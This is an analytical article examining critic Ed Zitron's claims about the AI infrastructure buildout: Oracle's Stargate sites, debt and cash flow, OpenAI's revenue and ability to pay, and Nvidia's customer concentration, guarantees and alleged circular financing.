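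- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* has that site reaching its projected size in the last quarter of 2028. SemiAnalysis warned that trouble with the gas supply could delay it by a year or two, as Авдеев (2026), in *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*, reported for the Russian outlet ServerNews.
- In Michigan, the builders broke ground on a $16 billion campus only around June 2026, as Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported.

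Zitron had said he did not see how Oracle could finish these sites before the beginning of 2029, which is within months of Epoch's dates. But data centers open one building at a time, and Oracle can collect rent on the finished buildings while it builds the rest.

Oracle is also delivering capacity faster than Zitron thought possible. It handed over 850 megawatts to its AI customers between the end of May and its September earnings call, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Oracle (2026) reported cloud infrastructure revenue of $7.4 billion for the quarter, up 121 percent. It needs to average $8.2 billion over the next three quarters to reach the $32 billion forecast for fiscal 2027, so it is close to the required pace.

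The forecast for the following year is much harder to meet. Revenue would have to rise by another $41 billion. Zitron cites rents of $12.5 million to $14 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, so the increase would require roughly 3 gigawatts of new capacity. Oracle would have to repeat its record quarter three or four times, early enough for the new buildings to earn rent for most of the year.

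### Oracle's debt and cash

Oracle has spent heavily on this construction. It reported free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, of negative $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. In the April podcast Zitron put it at negative $24.7 billion for a single quarter, but KSL's figure for that quarter is negative $11.5 billion. He seems to have used a twelve-month total. He also counted more than $115 billion that Oracle had raised or planned to raise from lenders and shareholders. Some of the borrowing stays off Oracle's balance sheet because the lenders are to be repaid from the income of particular sites, meaning OpenAI's payments. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P Global downgraded Oracle, to one step above junk according to Zitron.

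The downgrade also weakens part of SemiAnalysis's case for Oracle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had argued that Oracle could outcompete the neoclouds because it designed cheaper networks, bought servers directly from Foxconn, and could borrow at low rates thanks to its solid credit rating. Oracle still has the first two advantages, but another downgrade would end the third.

Oracle's free cash flow was negative $5.4 billion in the quarter reported in September 2026, a larger outflow than in the previous quarter but less than half that of two quarters earlier. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects, of which customers' prepayments covered $11.4 billion. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been about negative $17 billion. Oracle said that most of its new AI contracts require customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware. By June it had $75 billion of such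 commitments, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. This is the opposite of vendor financing, because the buyer is funding the seller.

The new contracts also make Oracle less dependent on OpenAI. Oracle's obligations had grown to $664 billion, so the $300 billion contract fell from 66 percent of the total to about 45 percent, assuming OpenAI signed nothing more.

Zitron doubts that Oracle could rent the sites to someone else if OpenAI stopped paying, and in July he noted that Oracle had warned of this risk in its annual report. There is some evidence that it could. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes how Microsoft took the space at Abilene when OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there. In the latest quarter, customers were using 97.9 percent of Oracle's GPUs, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity at a 20 percent premium. But if OpenAI defaulted, several gigawatts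 of capacity would come onto the market at once, probably when other AI companies were cutting back too.

### What OpenAI earns

In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published in November 2025, Zitron used leaked documents to estimate OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of that revenue, and the documents recorded payments to Microsoft of $865.9 million for January through September. Zitron multiplied the payments by five and concluded that OpenAI had brought in at least $4.33 billion over those nine months. He said he could not see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion it projected for the year.

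OpenAI did reach it. In June 2026, after the Financial Times had verified the accounts, Zitron himself reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion.

Growth in the last three months of the year cannot account for the difference. OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in that time, or $2.9 billion a month, but its monthly revenue was only approaching $2 billion at the end of the year, according to Techstrong's *OpenAI's Fast Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses*. It must therefore have earned at least $7 billion by the end of September. *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, had already reported $4.3 billion for the first six months, based on disclosures to shareholders. Zitron knew of this figure and said he could not reconcile it with his documents.

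Part of the explanation is that Microsoft also owed OpenAI a share of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models. The leaked payments were what remained after subtracting that share, as TechCrunch reported and The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* explains, so multiplying them by five underestimates OpenAI's revenue. But this may not account for the whole gap. The audited accounts list $303 million from Microsoft for all of 2025. If that was everything Microsoft owed, the correction adds only about $1.5 billion, while the gap by September was at least $2.7 billion. Some revenue, such as the $867 million that SoftBank paid OpenAI, may not have been subject to the 20 percent share, but even this would leave some of the gap unexplained.

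Zitron had called his estimate a minimum, and it was correct as a minimum. But he was wrong to treat it as a reason to doubt the $13 billion figure.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

The accounts give Zitron better evidence on costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost $20.9 billion on its operations. Its net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because of non-cash changes in the value of financial instruments during its conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI ended the year with nearly $25 billion in cash.

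Oracle has maintained that OpenAI can pay $60 billion a year, though OpenAI does not have to pay that much yet. Oracle expected only $32 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue from all its customers in fiscal 2027, and if OpenAI pays only for the computing it receives, construction delays also postpone its bills. Zitron's two objections therefore partly offset each other in the short run. According to figures in his April podcast, OpenAI expected revenue of about $30 billion and a loss of $25 billion for 2026. By July, it had received at least $50 billion of its $122 billion funding round.

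The bills grow quickly after that. OpenAI has also promised $250 billion to Microsoft and, over eight years, $138 billion to Amazon. In April, Zitron calculated that OpenAI needed $852 billion in combined revenue and investment through 2030 to keep up with its main computing contracts. In July, he described the same $852 billion as money OpenAI intended to "burn", which overstates the problem because customers would pay for part of it.

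How much of the contract OpenAI can pay depends on its growth. OpenAI projects annual revenue above $100 billion by 2028, which would require growth of about 80 percent a year from the $30 billion expected for 2026. Revenue grew faster than that in 2025, by 253 percent, so the target is possible. But OpenAI expects to lose more than $167 billion by the end of 2028 even if it meets that target. Its cash at the end of 2025 and the entire $122 billion funding round add up to less than $150 billion, and Zitron reported in July that it would probably delay its stock market listing until 2027. OpenAI will probably have to raise more money before Oracle finishes the new sites.

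## Where Nvidia's revenue comes from and how analysts answered

Oracle spends much of what it borrows for OpenAI's sites on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's sales also depend on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money. The extent of that dependence is hard to measure because Nvidia's filings give its largest customers' shares of revenue without naming the customers.

In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In the next quarter, four accounted for 61 percent. Part of the increase comes from counting four customers instead of two. Companies have to disclose every customer that brings in at least 10 percent of revenue, so the third and fourth largest in July must each have been below 10 percent, and the top four together below 59 percent. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports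 that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the six months to July 2026, or 44 percent in total. If no other customer reached 10 percent, the top four's share had fallen below 54 percent.

A direct customer buys from Nvidia itself and is often a server maker or distributor. Dell and Supermicro put Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to neoclouds, and Oracle gets servers from Foxconn. So "Customer A" in a filing may not be a cloud company. A server maker that supplied five cloud companies would appear as one large customer, while a cloud company that ordered through several server makers might not appear at all.

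Zitron used an estimate that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as final buyers, made up 42 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Nvidia now reports sales to hyperscalers separately. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, they bought $60.1 billion of its data center products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Hyperscalers accounted for 52 percent of total revenue and 56 percent of data center revenue. Judging by the growth rates Tunguz gives, their share of data center revenue was 69 percent a year earlier.

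Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, presented this shift as a strength, telling investors in August that the company was no longer tied to a few technology giants' budgets (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). But the shift also supports Zitron's earlier claim that Nvidia depended less on its customers than on their credit ratings and backers. Microsoft can pay for chips out of its profits, while a neocloud has to borrow. Nvidia counts neoclouds together with governments, start-ups and ordinary companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these buyers have weak credit. Zitron says he has found little evidence of large government projects.

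### How CoreWeave borrows

CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt in late 2025, mostly from buying Nvidia's chips. Its lenders had as security the chips, which they could seize if CoreWeave defaulted, and CoreWeave's contracts with the customers who rented them.

Nvidia made a $6.3 billion promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing through 2032. Spread evenly over seven years, that is $900 million a year, about a sixth of CoreWeave's annual revenue at the time. The promise gives lenders some protection if a data center sits empty, but it couldn't support CoreWeave by itself. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta were much larger, at $22 billion and $14 billion.

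The chips are good collateral only if they hold their value. Zitron doubts they do, because Nvidia releases a faster generation every year, and he points out that an A100, a chip from 2020, rented for only 99 cents an hour. That price is less damaging than he thinks, because a chip rented around the clock at that rate earns about $8,700 a year. An eight-chip A100 server originally cost $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip, so a five-year-old chip could still earn about a third of its original cost in a year, before power and other expenses. But this depends on demand, and if the AI labs cut back, the rental contracts and the collateral would lose value together.

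Huang acknowledged that the neoclouds relied on Nvidia's help. "If we didn't help CoreWeave exist, they would not exist," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview that Zitron quotes in *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*. Nvidia had invested early in such companies, bought their shares when they went public, and been their customer. Zitron concludes that Nvidia gets the benefits of vendor financing while banks and asset managers provide the loans and bear the losses.

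### Nvidia's memo and Zitron's reply

Nvidia wrote its November 2025 memo in response to the investor Michael Burry and to an online essay that accused the AI industry of a $610 billion fraud. Zitron also rejected the essay. He found that it attributed to the distributor Arrow Electronics statements about Nvidia that Arrow never made, and that it said Nvidia's inventory fell in a quarter when it rose.

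Nvidia denied vendor financing, pointing out that its customers took 53 days on average to pay. It also noted that $470 million held in escrow reduced the risk of its single $860 million guarantee.

The 53 days can be calculated from Nvidia's unpaid invoices, which were about $33 billion at the end of the October 2025 quarter, and its revenue for that quarter, which NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* gives as $57 billion. This is good evidence that Nvidia was not letting customers pay over several years. But it doesn't show where they got the money, because a neocloud that borrows from a bank can pay Nvidia just as promptly as Microsoft. The single guarantee also did not include the promise to CoreWeave, which was seven times as large but took the form of a purchase agreement.

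Zitron accepted most of Nvidia's memo and agreed that the company was neither a fraud like Enron nor as exposed as Lucent. He thought the growth in its inventory and unpaid invoices was normal for a company its size. But he objected to the wording of Nvidia's statement that it did not "disclose" any vendor financing, which is not the same as having none. He also described Nvidia's $2 billion investment in a separate company that would borrow more money, buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, much like the leasing plan reported for OpenAI.

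By mid-2026 Zitron was harsher, though he still knew of nothing "outright fraudulent". He now compared Nvidia to GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, which leased out equipment, took on customers' debts and invested in customers so that they could keep buying.

### From $860 million to $118 billion

Nvidia's guarantees then grew far beyond the one in the memo. In August 2026 they totaled $108.5 billion, including $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio. International Business Times reported that the total had reached $118 billion by November. The Ohio amount had not changed, so the other guarantees had risen from $3.5 billion to $13 billion in one quarter.

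The $118 billion is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter and less than twice its profit of $65.3 billion. Nvidia would have to pay the full amount only if defaults were widespread, and most of it will take effect in stages over many years. But the memo's reassurance in 2025 that Nvidia had guaranteed less than $1 billion no longer applied a year later.

Nvidia's support goes beyond guarantees. It has committed to $102 billion in cloud and data center leases, including $32 billion with neoclouds, according to Tunguz. Nvidia says it needs some of this capacity for its own research. But Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia had signed some leases of about 15 years that it expected to pass on to third parties. Nvidia is the tenant on such leases from the start and has to pay the rent itself if no one takes them over.

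In another arrangement, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of a neocloud's capacity. The promise satisfies the banks, and in return Nvidia gets a cut of the rent above that minimum. "We're not making loans," Kress said in August (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). She added that independent lenders judged every deal on its merits. The lenders do judge the deals, but they count Nvidia's promise to pay if other tenants don't among those merits.

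Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, sounded more cautious in November. She said the company would be "disciplined & selective" in its support, and she wanted neoclouds to bring their own capital and powered buildings. Tunguz links this stricter policy to a fall in the share of data center revenue from customers other than hyperscalers, from 45.3 to 44.1 percent. But the quarter had ended more than three weeks before she spoke, and sales to those customers still grew 18 percent.

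### How much revenue Nvidia supports

Zitron made his most serious charge in August 2026, in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*. He wrote that Nvidia's strategy was either to persuade the largest companies in the world to spend $100 billion a year or to keep "artificially inflating its revenues through circular financing". He also wrote that Nvidia funded most of its biggest customers. His own figures contradict this, because in the same newsletter he attributes 50 to 60 percent of Nvidia's chip sales to hyperscalers, which have far more money of their own than Nvidia gives anyone.

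The charge fits the AI labs better. By August, Nvidia had announced nearly $50 billion of investments in them. Its revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, should be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the last quarter. Even if the labs spent all of Nvidia's investment on its chips in that year, the money would account for only about 12 percent of its revenue.

The investments are very large, however, compared with the labs' own purchases. Kress estimated that the leading labs would contribute about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to a headline summary from EconoTimes. That is roughly $59 billion. Nvidia was investing nearly as much in these customers as it expected to earn from them in a year. But it may pay out the investments over a longer period, and the labs also spend on salaries and other suppliers.

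The guarantees and rental promises are harder to count because they can produce a sale without Nvidia spending any cash. If every data center sale to customers other than hyperscalers depended on Nvidia's help, that help would support 41 percent of revenue in the October 2026 quarter. The true figure must be lower, since these customers include governments and established companies that can pay without help. Nvidia's support is large enough to matter, but most of the company's revenue comes from customers that do not need it.

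Kress expects the labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. At the 75 percent growth Nvidia now forecasts, that would be about $185 billion. Nvidia's investments so far would cover little more than a quarter of that amount, so the labs would need much more revenue or much more money from other investors.

### Whether the chips would sell anyway

The analysts and executives who defend Nvidia have a good argument about supply. In August Huang said that demand was growing much faster than 70 percent a year, but that Nvidia's suppliers would not allow it to promise more than 70 percent. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, helping CoreWeave buy chips does not increase total sales, because the same chips would otherwise go to Microsoft or Google. In that case Nvidia supports neoclouds to influence who its customers are. It has good reason to want more neoclouds,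 because hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, as Tunguz points out, and neoclouds are not.

Nvidia had already described a shortage in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), where Kress said the cloud companies were sold out and installed chips, including older generations, were fully in use. She had an interest in saying so, but Oracle's experience supports her. Its customers were using nearly all of its chips in 2026, and it renewed or resold capacity at higher prices.

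Anthropic's growth also points to real demand. Zitron estimated its revenue at $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and Anthropic projected $833 million for December alone, an annual rate of $10 billion. But it spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in those nine months, so its revenue did not yet cover its computing costs. In August 2026 Kress counted nearly 20 AI start-ups with annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 two quarters earlier. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, said that AI was bringing in money faster than expected but that the industry's debt problem was "not going away".

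The cloud companies' order backlog had reached $2.5 trillion by November, according to EconoTimes. The backlog is weaker evidence because customers can sign contracts for more than they can pay. In July, Zitron put OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at $748 billion. If those contracts have not changed since, they make up about 30 percent of the backlog.

Kress also said that companies spend roughly 70 percent of their AI venture funding on computing. Venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, so this would be $280 billion. She meant the figure as proof of strong demand, but it supports Zitron's argument at least as much, because it describes the chain of payments he objects to. Some of the money may even be Nvidia's own. A chip shortage proves that buyers want more chips at current prices and with current funding, but not that they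 would want as many if they had to pay for them out of revenue.

### Six million Blackwell chips

Zitron also had a more basic reason to doubt the shortage, which was that he could not locate most of the GPUs Nvidia said it had shipped. Huang announced in 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Zitron estimated their power needs from the Abilene site, where 50,000 Blackwell chips need about 100 megawatts. At that rate, six million would need 12 gigawatts, or 15.6 with cooling and other overhead. He could not find data centers with that much power, and the Blackwell installations he could identify held fewer than a million chips in total. He suggested that the rest might be in warehouses.

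But Nvidia's revenue was too small to include the sale of six million chips of the kind installed at Abilene. Each building there holds $2.43 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about $48,600 per chip, so six million would have cost $292 billion. Nvidia's highest quarterly revenue up to then was $57 billion, and four quarters at that level would have totaled $228 billion for all its products.

The likely explanation is that Huang counted each chip as two GPUs. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and in 2025 he began calling each piece a GPU. If so, Nvidia had shipped three million chips, worth about $146 billion, which fits its revenue. Those chips would need 7.8 gigawatts of power, half of Zitron's figure.

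This still leaves more than two million chips that he could not locate. But he relied mainly on public announcements, and cloud companies rarely publish how many chips they have installed at each site. Some chips probably could not be used yet for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that his company lacked finished buildings to plug chips into and might have some sitting in inventory. A delay of several months between delivery and use would explain the gap without any fake demand.

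Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled over the following year, to $107.6 billion a quarter, which also counts against the idea that warehouses were full of unused chips. Customers with millions of idle chips would have had a strong reason to order fewer, especially as Nvidia was raising its prices. Zitron replies that they buy because they fear falling behind. That could explain some early orders, but it hardly explains why companies would double their spending when they still had no use for the chips they had already bought.

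### Those who share the worry

Other observers accept that the demand is real but worry about how customers pay for it. Gerut quotes Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, who said the July 2026 reports of a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI raised the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's bonds from $40,000 to $82,000. He also thought it was dangerous for Nvidia to raise prices by about 15 percent when its customers did not know whether AI would pay off. Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, wrote that Nvidia was changing from a technology company into a finance company.

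Central banks are concerned that several of these companies could get into trouble together. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both discussed circular financing in their 2026 reports. In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It also said the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion in bonds in 2026, which is over a third of the $800 billion that five of the biggest spenders were expected to invest that year. The defense that most of Nvidia's customers pay from their own cash flow is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, even for hyperscalers. They remain much safer borrowers than CoreWeave, because they can repay their bonds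 from other businesses if their AI investments do poorly. But they would then have little reason to keep buying chips at the same rate, and Nvidia would lose those sales even if it had never financed a customer.
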